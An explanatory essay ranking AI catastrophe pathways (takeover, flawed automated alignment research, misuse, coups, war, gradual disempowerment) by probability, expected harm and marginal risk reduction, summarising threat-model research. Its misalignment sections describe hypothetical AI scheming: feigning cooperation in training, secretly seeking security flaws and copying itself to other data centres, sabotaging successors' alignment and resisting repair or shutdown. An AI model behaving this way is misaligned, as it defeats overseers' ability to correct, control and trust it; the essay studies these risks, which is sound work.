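# Comparing the importance of AI failure pathways

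## The main pathways and what it means to rank them

A failure pathway is a causal route from the development or use of artificial intelligence (AI) to a catastrophe. Researchers have described several for advanced AI. An AI system might pursue its own aims and take control away from people. Terrorists might use AI to make a biological weapon, or a small group might use it to take over a government. People might also lose influence slowly, as machines take over the work that now gives people a say in how the world runs.

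Many researchers accept that all of these pathways are possible but disagree about which matters most. The disagreement has practical consequences because a year spent researching one pathway mostly cannot be spent on another. It is also harder to settle than it looks, since two people can agree on every probability and still rank the pathways differently. They may mean different things by "matters most" or count different events as catastrophes. A pathway's relative importance therefore always depends on a stated measure.

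### Six pathways

In a misaligned takeover, one or more misaligned AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. In a typical story, a company trains a very capable system whose goals differ from the ones its engineers wanted. The system behaves well until it has access to enough computers and money, and then it locks out the people who could shut it down. Such a system would be scheming, which means deliberately hiding its aims to pursue them later. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, breaks the argument into four claims: some AI systems will be capable enough to pose an existential risk, some capable systems will have misaligned goals, some of these will seek power to achieve their goals, and their power-seeking will permanently disempower humanity.

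Power-seeking separates this pathway from an ordinary accident. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) contrasts nuclear contamination, which is merely hard to clean up, with a strategic agent with conflicting goals, which would actively resist attempts to stop it. On his account, a system that doesn't seek power can still do a lot of harm, but the power it already has limits how much.

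Another pathway to failure is unreliable alignment work, often called "slop", which is AI-produced safety research that looks sound but is wrong. Alignment research tries to give AI systems the aims that people intend, and a leading plan is to have AI agents do more and more of it. Each generation of agents would help researchers judge whether the next is safe to deploy. The failure occurs when the agents produce a convincing but mistaken safety assessment, the human reviewers miss the mistake, and the developer deploys a misaligned successor.

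*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this could happen without any scheming. Reviewers may miss an error in an individual result. Even if every result is right, the people who combine them may treat them as independent evidence when the results share assumptions and come from agents with the same training. The paper distinguishes this failure, in which developers believe they have aligned the next system, from one in which everybody knows that nobody has found a way to align it. Other sciences usually correct such errors by testing, but in alignment an error may not be exposed until the system is deployed.

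Misuse is people deliberately using AI to cause harm. For example, a terrorist group with no trained biologists might rely on an AI system's expertise to make a pathogen and release it. AI-assisted cyberattacks on power grids or water supplies are also misuse.

In an AI-enabled seizure of power, a person or small group uses AI to take illegitimate control of at least a state. Coups usually need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. A head of government could replace them with AI systems that obey only him, leaving nobody who can refuse. This pathway can also lead to misaligned takeover. A commenter on the post *AI-enabled coups* argued that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems and could not easily use people to keep the systems in check, so misaligned systems could take power for themselves.

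AI-worsened war covers conflicts that AI makes more likely or more destructive. A state that expects its rival's AI to bring lasting military superiority might attack while it still can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives a reason to take state rivalry seriously: the demand for the most powerful systems will probably come from states that want to expand their international influence.

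The last of the six is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, government and culture. It requires no malicious actor or sudden event. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people fairly well at present partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. They think the second reason is easy to underestimate because it has always been present. Wages have made up about 60% of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of it. If firms replace workers with cheaper AI, and governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits, then governments lose a reason to keep their citizens content. Each change also makes the others harder to resist, since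 the firms that gain money can spend it on influencing policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in an irreversible loss of human influence even if every AI system did what its designer intended.

### From possible to important

An argument that a pathway is possible establishes only that its probability is above zero, and ranking pathways requires much more than that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Hadshar's conclusion that the evidence hardly allows anyone to be very sure either that the existential risk from misaligned power-seeking is large or that there is no such risk. Someone who accepts this about takeover, and something similar about the other five pathways, still has no ranking of the six.

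*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that misaligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities comparable to a person's) poses catastrophic risks and that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, but it leaves open which danger is more important. A system that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a user who wants to kill people. The paper also argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although techniques that don't are possible in principle. A developer choosing among existing techniques therefore has a reason to rank the two dangers. A somewhat higher risk of misuse may be acceptable if takeover is much the larger danger, but probably not if misuse is.

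### Four measures

Probability is the simplest measure: the chance that a pathway leads to a catastrophe by some date.

A pathway's conditional share is the probability that it caused an AI catastrophe, given that one has happened. If every catastrophe had exactly one cause, the share would be the pathway's probability divided by the sum of all the pathways' probabilities. This formula fails when causes overlap. A conditional share does not measure how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the total risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 80% can both give takeover a share of one half.

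Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its severity, so a rare disaster can outrank a common one if it is severe enough.

Marginal risk reduction is the expected harm that one more unit of effort on a pathway would remove, where a unit might be a researcher's year or a million dollars. It equals the pathway's expected harm multiplied by the fraction that the extra unit would remove. This measure is the most directly relevant to deciding where additional effort should go. It depends on how much people have already done, because early safeguards against a danger often achieve more than later ones.

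The figures in the next example are invented to show the arithmetic. Severity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means human extinction or an equally complete loss.

| Pathway (invented figures) | Probability | Severity | Fraction of risk that extra effort removes | Expected harm | Marginal risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 10% | 1 | 2% | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Misuse | 20% | 0.05 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.001 |
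| Gradual disempowerment | 15% | 0.5 | 4% | 0.075 | 0.003 |

Misuse is the most probable of the three. Takeover has the largest expected harm, at 0.10, compared with 0.075 for gradual disempowerment and 0.01 for misuse. Gradual disempowerment ranks first on marginal risk reduction, at 0.003, compared with 0.002 and 0.001 for the other two. Three people could read the same table and each name a different pathway as the most important without disagreeing about the facts.

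Some of these rankings are more sensitive to the assumptions than others. Misuse would have to be ten times as severe to match takeover on expected harm. But if extra effort removed 2.5% of the risk from gradual disempowerment instead of 4%, the marginal figure for disempowerment would fall to about 0.0019, and takeover would rank above it. These percentages are guesses, because there are no observed cases of extra effort averting an AI catastrophe.

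An attempt at such a calculation shows a further difficulty. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, a running collection of short posts on AI safety, asks how much existential risk would disappear if humanity became completely robust to biological catastrophe. Larsen puts the chance of AI takeover at around 70%. He guesses that stopping every takeover attempt in the early part of AI's self-improvement would remove about a quarter of that risk, because in the other cases the systems would wait or keep control of their successors. He guesses that about a third of those early attempts would use a biological weapon. A third of a quarter of 70% is roughly 6 percentage points, which he raises to 8 to allow for later systems that also rely on biology. He calls all these numbers rough and expects further debate would change them substantially.

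An AI without a biological route might take the next easiest one. Larsen finds this argument persuasive, but not fully, partly because a harder takeover gives people more time to notice the misalignment and respond. Still, the factor of one third is an estimate of how often early attempts would go through biology. If some blocked systems switched to robots or political manipulation, closing the biological route would save less than 8 points.

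Research agendas often mix the measures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Mistakes are harms that an AI system causes without knowing it. Structural risks come from competition, incentives or institutions rather than from a single faulty system or malicious user. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes largely on grounds of probability, since ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm from them much less likely. It leaves out structural risks because they often need new norms or institutions, which a developer is poorly placed to supply. This second reason concerns what DeepMind could achieve, not how large structural risks are, so a government with the same beliefs might well start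 with them.

### Thresholds and time horizons

All four measures depend on what counts as a catastrophe. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, uses a low threshold. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

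If the threshold for a catastrophe is 50 deaths, one successful cyberattack on a hospital network could qualify, and misuse has many chances to produce such an event. If the threshold is a million deaths, most cyberattacks no longer qualify, but an engineered pandemic or a war between major powers still does. If the threshold is extinction, even fewer events qualify, because a pandemic or a war that kills a billion people still leaves survivors who can rebuild. In the invented example, where only one of the three pathways can happen, the conditional shares are 44% for misuse, 33% for gradual disempowerment and 22% for takeover if a catastrophe of any size counts. If only outcomes with a severity of at least 0.5 count, misuse falls to zero, gradual disempowerment rises to 60% and takeover rises to 40%.

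The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the number in it. Gradual disempowerment cannot count under the Californian definition, however bad it becomes, because a slow loss of human influence involves no single incident. Whether it counts also depends on the difference between extinction and existential catastrophe, which people sometimes treat as the same. Extinction means that no humans are left. Existential catastrophe also includes the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects; the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Hadshar cites, defines it as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable or even grow richer but no longer direct the economy, from the harsher absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe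 if it were permanent, even if nobody died from it.

The ranking also depends on the time horizon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes risks that are already materialising, with documented harms, from others that are more uncertain but could be severe. A minister who looks five years ahead has more reason to weight the documented harms heavily than someone who cares about the whole century. Shah and colleagues make a choice of this kind when they plan for systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks and leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work.

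Suppose that, in the invented example, 13 of the 15 percentage points for gradual disempowerment fall after 2045, and all of the risk from the other two pathways falls before. The expected harm from gradual disempowerment up to 2045 is then 2% times 0.5, or 0.01, which is no more than the expected harm from misuse. Its marginal figure shrinks to 0.0004, and the pathway drops from first place to last.

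### Who draws up the list

A ranking also depends on which items it includes. In 2026, one AI safety researcher described how their own list had changed. In June 2025, after four years of familiarity with the subject, they took about ten minutes to list four threats: a misaligned and highly capable AI agent, economic disruption, misuse, and a world war fought with AI tools. In March 2026, they cut the list to three for a slide in a lecture to master's students. They made economic disruption part of gradual disempowerment and moved war into misuse, reasoning that the danger in both war and misuse comes from the humans using the tools.

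By June 2026 the same researcher was sorting threats by whether the source is human or AI and whether agency is concentrated in one actor or spread across many. Unlike the earlier lists, this made misuse by a small malicious group and misuse by a state or large corporation look like separate problems, because releasing AI models openly adds to the first danger, whereas keeping them in few hands adds to the second. It also gave separate entries to races between AI companies and to harm from many interacting AI systems with none of them in charge. The March version, by contrast, came from wanting a tidier slide. It removed war as a separate item in the ranking and would have made misuse look bigger, with no new evidence about either.

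Splitting an item can also change which one ranks first. In the invented example, takeover has the highest expected harm, at 0.10. If 4 of its 10 percentage points come from unreliable alignment work and someone lists those separately, the two parts have expected harms of 0.04 and 0.06, and gradual disempowerment leads with 0.075. There is no neutral way to decide whether to make that split. Unreliable alignment work and scheming can end in the same event, so someone who sorts by outcomes will merge them. But they call for different remedies, which gives someone choosing research projects good reason to keep them separate.

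Gradual disempowerment attracts this dispute more than most pathways. Larsen thinks the term lumps together several scenarios whose solutions have little to do with each other. Competition among AI systems might consume every surplus that could have gone to humans, the systems might never have acted in human interests, or the race might wreck the environment early on, for example by boiling the oceans. Someone who replied to his post suggested that he had missed the concept, arguing that the world already contains influence-seeking systems other than individual humans, and that these may gain power over people even if no AI is misaligned. On this view, thinking only of AI serving "human principals" overlooks that a group of humans does not behave like a single human. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual scenarios, also finds that the label covers different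 accounts, some centred on humans losing influence and others on uninterrupted progress towards a technological singularity. Larsen seems right at least that a single probability for "gradual disempowerment" is hard to interpret until its author specifies which of these scenarios it includes.

Other researchers have tried to divide the field more systematically. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) proposes describing risks along a set of dimensions and then mapping step-by-step causal pathways, which it describes as notably lacking. Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of remedy they need, and warn that their four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Their example is a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy of it. The overlap matters little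 when choosing safeguards, because a developer can apply the remedies for both misuse and misalignment. But anyone who wants to give each pathway a share of the total risk has to decide where that case goes, or count it twice.

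## Arguments over how misaligned AI would do the most harm

Researchers who rank misalignment first often have different events in mind. Some picture one system overpowering everyone within weeks. Others picture an economy full of AI systems that people can no longer steer, or a company that relies entirely on safety research that turns out to be wrong. All of them think developers don't yet know how to give a very capable system the aims they intend. They disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve, how well people can check alignment research, and how competently companies and governments will behave.

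### One system that outgrows all opposition

The oldest of these accounts comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It assumes that intelligence puts few limits on a system's goals, so a highly intelligent system could have a goal that nobody intended. Understanding people better wouldn't correct that goal. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose final goal is to make people happy may realise that its programmers never meant it to act as it plans to, but this wouldn't change its plan, because its goal is to make people happy rather than to do what its programmers meant.

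Another premise is that money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. In *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. It could order a million paperclips with its designers' money, but they would then notice and turn it off. Or it could do whatever people ask while secretly looking for security flaws, copy itself to other data centres, and make paperclips once nobody can stop it. The second plan yields far more paperclips. A capable system therefore has a reason to cooperate while it is weak and stop cooperating once it is strong, a switch Bostrom called a "treacherous turn".

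These premises give an AI a motive for takeover. To succeed alone, it must also improve so quickly that no rival AI or government can catch up. Critics usually reject the assumption that AI will improve this quickly. If AI improves over years, several companies and states will probably own systems of similar strength, and each will limit what the others can do.

The alignment researcher Nate Soares calls his newer version of the argument the "sharp left turn". He predicts that AI research will at some point produce a system that masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, and that the techniques that kept earlier systems aligned will stop working at the same point. This is because, he argues, being good at achieving things has a coherent structure that many kinds of training will find, but that structure doesn't determine what the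 system tries to achieve.

The DeepMind reviewers thought Soares had given little direct argument for this. He relies on an analogy with human evolution, in which people became intelligent without coming to care about spreading their genes. But evolution was not a deliberate attempt to instil that goal, whereas AI developers would be trying to instil goals robustly. Machine learning had also shown little sign of sudden jumps. Even "grokking", where a model abruptly starts to solve problems it has not seen before, arguably reflects circuits that develop gradually during training. But the reviewers added that Soares's account is compatible with smooth progress so far. This makes it hard to refute in advance, which is a weakness in an argument about probabilities.

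This account would rank higher if general ability leapt from one model to the next, or if a system improved itself much faster than competitors could copy it. It would rank lower if several developers stayed close to one another in capability. Good institutions matter mainly beforehand, because a government that needs months to respond can do little against a system that wins in days.

### Losing control across a whole economy

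Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, opens *What failure looks like* (2019) by calling sudden AI takeover a stereotype and saying that failure probably won't look like that. He expects people to use AI widely before anything goes badly wrong. He concedes that if progress is fast enough, he expects something closer to the stereotype, because the same problems would play out inside one laboratory.

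Part I of his essay argues that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, but badly for other goals. A campaign can test which messages get Bob to vote for Alice, but no such test shows whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between the two kinds of goals. A police force using machine learning could reduce complaints by creating a false sense of security and hiding its failures. Companies would maximise profit, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

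In Christiano's scenario, people notice these problems for a while and choose better measures. Then this repair work becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand it to AI systems that also pursue measurable targets. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Many people get richer for a time, and informed observers can honestly disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. The result is close to gradual disempowerment.

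Critics reject the claim that repair must fail. The DeepMind reviewers found this claim less believable if no system actively resists repair, since gradual change gives people time to adjust their measures and AI could help them reason about it. They also doubted that the outcome would be much worse than a society steered by shareholders or corrupt officials.

Christiano gave a partial answer in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. He argued that once people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way of getting it done, and the AI workforce could prevent them from taking the work back. The first point is about dependence, but the second assumes that the AI systems would resist. The reviewers noticed the same ambiguity in the essay. They analysed Part I without power-seeking, although Christiano's later comments suggest that he had imagined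 AI systems seeking power.

Part II explains where the resistance could come from. Training searches through an enormous number of policies, meaning ways of deciding what to do, and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence will score well as long as pleasing its overseers is the best way to gain influence. Many goals lead to such behaviour, whereas the intended goal is very specific. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. He is somewhat reassured that training changes successful policies gradually, because a system may already be doing roughly the right thing by the time it is sophisticated enough to seek influence well.

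Christiano argues that once some AI systems seek influence, rewarding systems that seem harmless only teaches them to seem harmless. Catching them requires an overseer that understands more than they do, and if that overseer is also an AI, it is under the same pressure. Small disasters follow, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. The irreversible disaster probably comes during a war, a serious cyberattack or a natural disaster, when society could not recover from many systems failing together. A few systems stop behaving as intended, the disruption spreads, and other systems then have more to gain by controlling what comes next than by cooperating. Christiano also describes a bloodless version in which military leaders give an order and the automated army ignores it.

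In this scenario, no system has to be able to defeat the world alone, but many systems must have acquired the wrong motives, and people must have given them control of important things. The DeepMind reviewers questioned both requirements. They wrote that Christiano had not shown why training would find a deceptive strategy, and that there was limited evidence of power-seeking in the systems of 2022. They also asked why governments wouldn't simply require humans to stay in charge of the military.

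Part II therefore ranks higher if AI improves slowly enough to spread through armies and police forces but people still can't tell which systems have the wrong aims. It ranks lower if there is a working manual alternative, though Christiano thinks reducing dependence on AI could be very expensive. He also warns that institutions that are good at stopping small failures early may never see the medium-sized failure that would have persuaded them to do more.

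In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says he could remove almost any one of the factors he discusses and some risk would remain. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he guessed that failing to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation, and more if AI arrives soon, though he called the figure made up. Because it is an expected loss, it isn't directly comparable to another researcher's probability of takeover.

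### What DeepMind found in 2022

By 2022, DeepMind researchers had compared ten accounts of this kind, sorting them by the technical cause of misalignment and by the path from there to catastrophe. Their review is part of a collection, *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022), credited to Zac Kenton, Shah and six colleagues.

In eight of the ten accounts, including Soares's and Part II of Christiano's essay, the harm comes from misaligned power-seeking. In the other two, Part I of Christiano's essay and a story by Andrew Critch, it comes from many systems interacting. In Critch's story, companies automate management and then engineering to avoid losing to competitors. Competition pushes all of them the same way, whichever company starts. Eventually the automated companies trade mainly with each other and use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Commenters objected that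 this would not threaten human existence if each AI system were aligned with its own user.

The accounts differed more on causes. Five of them combined specification gaming, where a system exploits flaws in the feedback it receives, with goal misgeneralisation, where it learns a goal that fitted its training but makes it behave in unintended ways in new situations. Soares and Evan Hubinger relied on misgeneralisation, while a paper by Michael Cohen and colleagues relied on specification gaming. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* (2023) later called this classification inadequate, arguing that some of the causes needed finer distinctions.

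The team concluded that alignment researchers may agree more than their disputes suggest. That seems fair about mechanisms, but it doesn't settle how to rank them. The eight-out-of-ten figure counts published arguments, several of which draw on the same earlier ideas. The reviewers also judged each account by how well it would help them choose research projects, and warned readers against treating their comments as an overall verdict. Shah argued in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* that a good account needs to explain both how developers build powerful AI and how it leads to catastrophe, and that the field did not yet have compelling examples. The review found the first explanation missing from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which breaks the argument for catastrophe into steps but doesn't describe how the dangerous systems come about.

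### Scheming as the central danger

Several of the ten accounts depend on a system that behaves well in training for strategic reasons. Carlsmith (2023) examines this possibility in the most detail, in *Scheming AIs*. He uses "scheming" only for a system that tries to do well in training so that it or other AIs can gain power later. Bowkis and colleagues use the word for any agent that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, so estimates of how common scheming is may not be comparable.

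On Carlsmith's account, a schemer must understand that it is an AI in training and what the training rewards. It must also care about what happens after the "episode", the period over which training pressures it to perform, and believe that scoring well now will bring more power later. He compares the usual version of scheming to an employee whose brain is wired to a machine that keeps adjusting it to make the employee a better widget engineer. The employee would rather compose music, but engineering excellent widgets might keep the machine from changing those musical values until the employee can escape.

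Part of the case for expecting schemers is that many different long-term goals would motivate a system to do well in training, if doing well is a good way to gain power. The goals that produce equally good performance without scheming are much more specific. Training might therefore give a system a schemer's goal by accident, or push it towards one because that is an easy way to improve its score.

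Carlsmith put the probability at about 25% that an AI system trained with standard methods would perform well in training in substantial part because doing so would help it gain power later. This assumes that the system is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and was trained on varied, long real-world tasks. He said the number was a gut estimate. He expected the risk to grow with more powerful models, and thought that shorter training tasks or more intensive testing early in training might reduce it.

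The chance of catastrophe from scheming is below 25%, since a schemer may never get an opportunity or may fail when it tries. Carlsmith still considers scheming the scariest form of misalignment because it undermines other safeguards. For example, a system rewarded for collecting gold coins might learn to want anything made of gold. If researchers put it in a room full of gold cupcakes, it will go for the cupcakes and reveal the mistake. A schemer in the same room would work out what the researchers wanted to see and take the coins. It might also sabotage efforts to align later systems while people still controlled it, which would make other failures more likely.

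Critics argue that even if many goals would motivate scheming, it does not follow that training will probably produce it. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) says such arguments provide essentially no evidence that ordinary language-model training, followed by training on human feedback, will eventually become unsafe by itself. But this critique excludes systems that developers deliberately train to pursue goals autonomously. Carlsmith assumes a goal-directed system from the start, and his 25% estimate covers training on long real-world tasks, so the two positions conflict less than the paper's title suggests. Carlsmith's argument is the relevant one if developers mostly sell autonomous agents.

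Carlsmith gives weight to the pressures against scheming. Scheming takes extra reasoning, which may reduce a system's performance. Hubinger had argued that large models tend towards scheming anyway, because almost any simple long-term goal can motivate it, whereas an accurate description of what people want is complicated. Carlsmith guesses that the burden of extra reasoning outweighs this advantage, since schemers and honest systems both need detailed concepts of human values. Before a system understands its situation, training also penalises long-term goals that make it sacrifice reward. Scheming may also fail to protect a system's goals, because training might keep changing them however well the system performs.

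Since 2023, Carlsmith has paid more attention to how scheming would affect AI-run research. In an April 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he called safely automating alignment research basically the key question for solving alignment. His essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) first considers how to evaluate research from systems that aren't scheming, then adds scheming as a further difficulty. Buck Shlegeris, who researches methods for restraining misaligned AI, still considers scheming the main plausible source of catastrophic risk from the earliest dangerous systems.

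Reliable tools for reading a model's goals would lower scheming's rank more than good behaviour in tests could, because an honest system and a schemer would both behave well in tests. Rapid capability gains would raise scheming's rank by giving researchers less time to develop those tools. Competent developers could lower it by keeping training tasks short, but they would have to give up some commercially valuable abilities.

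### Convincing research that is wrong

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks this attention to scheming is misplaced. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he argues that slop is the typical route to disaster. In his simplified model, developers first build transformative AI of roughly human ability and later build superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability. Superintelligence will kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone solves hard alignment problems beforehand. The early systems are too weak to be the main threat, but they matter chiefly because developers will ask them to solve those problems.

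In Wentworth's scenario, the early AI's alignment solution looks fine at first glance. The researchers have experience only with weaker systems and can't test the solution on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, so they accept it and the company goes ahead. Wentworth thinks adding intermediate generations of AI doesn't help, because each one has to pass sound research to the next.

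Wentworth says that many researchers put the chance of catastrophe between 2% and 20% because they are estimating how often early AI would scheme successfully. He finds that range sensible for early scheming but thinks most of the danger comes from other sources.

Bowkis and colleagues describe the same kind of failure. They set aside sabotage and an open failure to find a solution, but don't claim that undetected errors are more likely than either. *Agenda reflection testing automated alignment* (2026), which draws on Wentworth's argument, adds that early successes might leave little margin for error if the research suddenly starts to fail.

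The strongest reply is that a system that isn't scheming has no reason to behave differently when it notices a test, so researchers can give it problems they know how to grade and retrain it where it fails. One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that AI systems would show they could produce more than slop when they solved old puzzles in physics and biology and made surprising predictions that turned out to be correct.

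Wentworth answered that the same systems could make real breakthroughs in physics while producing slop in alignment. Problems with checkable answers differ systematically from problems without them, so skill at one kind may not carry over to the other. Training makes this worse because human evaluators have predictable biases when answers are hard to verify, and an output that appeals to those biases can score higher than a correct one. He pointed out that AI already does its most impressive work in mathematics and programming competitions, where checking is easiest. When another commenter suggested that a competent AI would know it was writing slop, he replied that its training might not reward it for trying to avoid that.

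This answers the physics example well by showing that success in one field can't certify work in another, but it doesn't show that most alignment research is uncheckable. Carlsmith doubts that it is. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* he compares much of it to biology or computer science, where human evaluation has a decent record, and expects market pressure to help solve the remaining difficulties. He plans to automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the methods for evaluating the rest. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that automated researchers had reduced several measurable alignment failures, with the best method outperforming ideas from experienced researchers. Those failures came with benchmarks, though, so the result concerns the kind of work Wentworth already expects AI to do well.

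Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the checkable part can be separated so cleanly from the rest. Writing code for an experiment is a "crisp" task, with a clear standard of success. Deciding what the experiment implies about a more powerful system is "fuzzy", and even routine jobs contain fuzzy choices. An agent that searches for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds. It may also make mistakes unlike human ones, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model being examined that it is being tested for scheming. Human feedback then removes the errors that reviewers notice, so those that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss.

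Wentworth's claim is strongest for judgements about systems that don't exist yet and weakest for experiments on existing systems. His ranking would no longer hold if automated researchers repeatedly made risky predictions about the next generation of models that proved correct. Fast capability gains would strengthen his case, because each new system would be less like the ones researchers had studied.

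The ranking also depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. One commenter put made-up numbers on Wentworth's two stages, with a 10% risk from early AI and a 99% risk from superintelligence. Humanity's chance of surviving both is then 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. Halving the early risk raises this to 0.95%, while cutting the later risk by one percentage point, to 98%, doubles it to 1.8%. Wentworth's priorities look right on those numbers. If the later risk is instead 2%, the chance of survival starts at 88.2%, and halving the early risk adds 4.9 percentage points, while halving the later risk adds only 0.9. Someone could therefore accept everything Wentworth says about slop and still rank early scheming higher because they are less pessimistic about superintelligence.

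Wentworth and Shlegeris never settled their central disagreement. Shlegeris thinks scheming would make slop much harder to deal with. Wentworth expects early scheming to be rare or easy enough to catch, perhaps just by reading the model's written reasoning. About eight months after the post appeared, Wentworth wrote that each had identified the other's crux but neither had argued against it in depth.

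### Moderately capable AI and incompetent institutions

Some of Wentworth's variants involve no faulty research. In one, the company never asks its AI to work on aligning superintelligence. In another, managers only want the alignment team to make the project look responsible. In a third, a large organisation takes a sound solution and implements a dumbed-down version that doesn't work. A commenter objected that these are leadership problems that technical research would not solve. Wentworth replied that deep technical understanding makes good leadership easier, as it has in electrical engineering, where regulators can base rules on models that work. Anyone who counts bad management as a separate pathway will still give slop a smaller share than he does.

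In 2026, a writer on AI safety argued for treating incompetence as a separate route to catastrophe. Most takeover stories, the writer said, need a brilliant AI because they assume it must beat a reasonably competent civilisation. A civilisation that responds badly to new technology might lose to a much weaker AI.

The AI in this account is slightly better than humans in the areas that matter. It can do original science but can't rapidly improve itself. It has openly bad goals and works slowly on a dangerous virus with help from human sympathisers. Parts of the project appear on public blogs. The people who notice have no authority, while those with authority are busy, have accepted assurances that the danger is exaggerated, or are taking part. A competent society would catch and contain the system. The argument's main premise is that ours might not, and the writer cites the AI industry's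 safety record as evidence.

One critic accepted the premise of incompetence but argued that, without rapid self-improvement, a disaster that kills everybody is much less likely. AI research depends on chip factories, laboratories and working software, and a large enough disaster would wreck them while people were still alive. For example, the internet might fill with scams and sabotaged code until it was nearly unusable, which would stall AI development. This objection is persuasive if the threshold is extinction, but much weaker if the threshold is a million deaths, which a clumsy attack with a virus could easily exceed.

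The rank of low-competence failure depends most on how competent institutions are. If regulators and companies act promptly on clear warnings, it drops well below the other accounts. Slow capability gains raise its rank by lengthening the period in which AI is dangerous but not overwhelming. Progress in checking alignment research barely changes its rank, because in this account people can already see that the system is dangerous.

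The 2026 writer still expects superintelligence to be deadly if humanity gets that far, so the claim is partly about which failure comes first. Several people in the discussion hoped for a near miss that would do enough damage to make organisations careful without being fatal. The writer agreed that most futures in which humanity survives probably include one.

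## Arguments comparing misaligned AI, human misuse and gradual disempowerment

Whether people or AI systems pose the larger danger depends partly on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, the most powerful systems will do what their operators want. Misaligned takeover is then unlikely, but some operators may want to kill people or take over a country. If alignment is hard, nobody, including would-be dictators, can reliably direct those systems. Preventing misuse would then leave most of the danger in place.

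### How the ranking depends on alignment

Whether misuse or takeover is the greater risk depends partly on how likely alignment is to succeed. Let *a* be the probability that the most powerful systems are aligned with their operators, *m* the probability of a misuse catastrophe if they are, and *t* the probability of takeover if they aren't. The risk from misuse is then *a* × *m*, and the risk from takeover is (1 − *a*) × *t*. If *m* is 20% and *t* is 50%, a 50% chance of alignment gives a 10% risk from misuse and a 25% risk from takeover, while a 90% chance gives 18% and 5%. With these values, misuse is the greater risk when *a* is above about 71%.

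The figures are invented, but they illustrate how someone can rank misuse first and still want better alignment. Raising *a* from 50% to 90% cuts the combined risk from 35% to 23%, even though the risk of misuse grows. Better alignment would increase the combined risk only if *m* were larger than *t*.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the underlying problem the "AGI alignment dilemma". One half of it comes from the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argues that a completely aligned AGI, by definition, tries to do whatever its operators want. Such an AGI could give them far more power than any existing technology does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung deny that the dilemma is strict, because a system can be partly aligned, a possibility the calculation above leaves out.

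Misuse doesn't require full alignment. A terrorist may need only a few correct answers about a pathogen, and a system that often disobeys or makes mistakes might still supply them. A dictator needs AI systems to carry out plans over many years, so poor alignment is a greater obstacle to a stable dictatorship run through AI than to bioterrorism. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that some degrees of partial alignment could make a single catastrophic act of misuse possible while barely lowering the chance of AI takeover.

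The same paper distinguishes static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system has goals that match its operators' current goals, while a dynamically aligned system's goals change along with its operators'. A ruler whose plans change from year to year needs dynamic alignment. Static alignment leaves less scope for elaborate misuse, but it can become misalignment as soon as the operators want something new. The paper leaves open which type current training produces. Training a model to follow arbitrary instructions seems to produce dynamic alignment, while training it towards a fixed set of preferences seems to produce static alignment.

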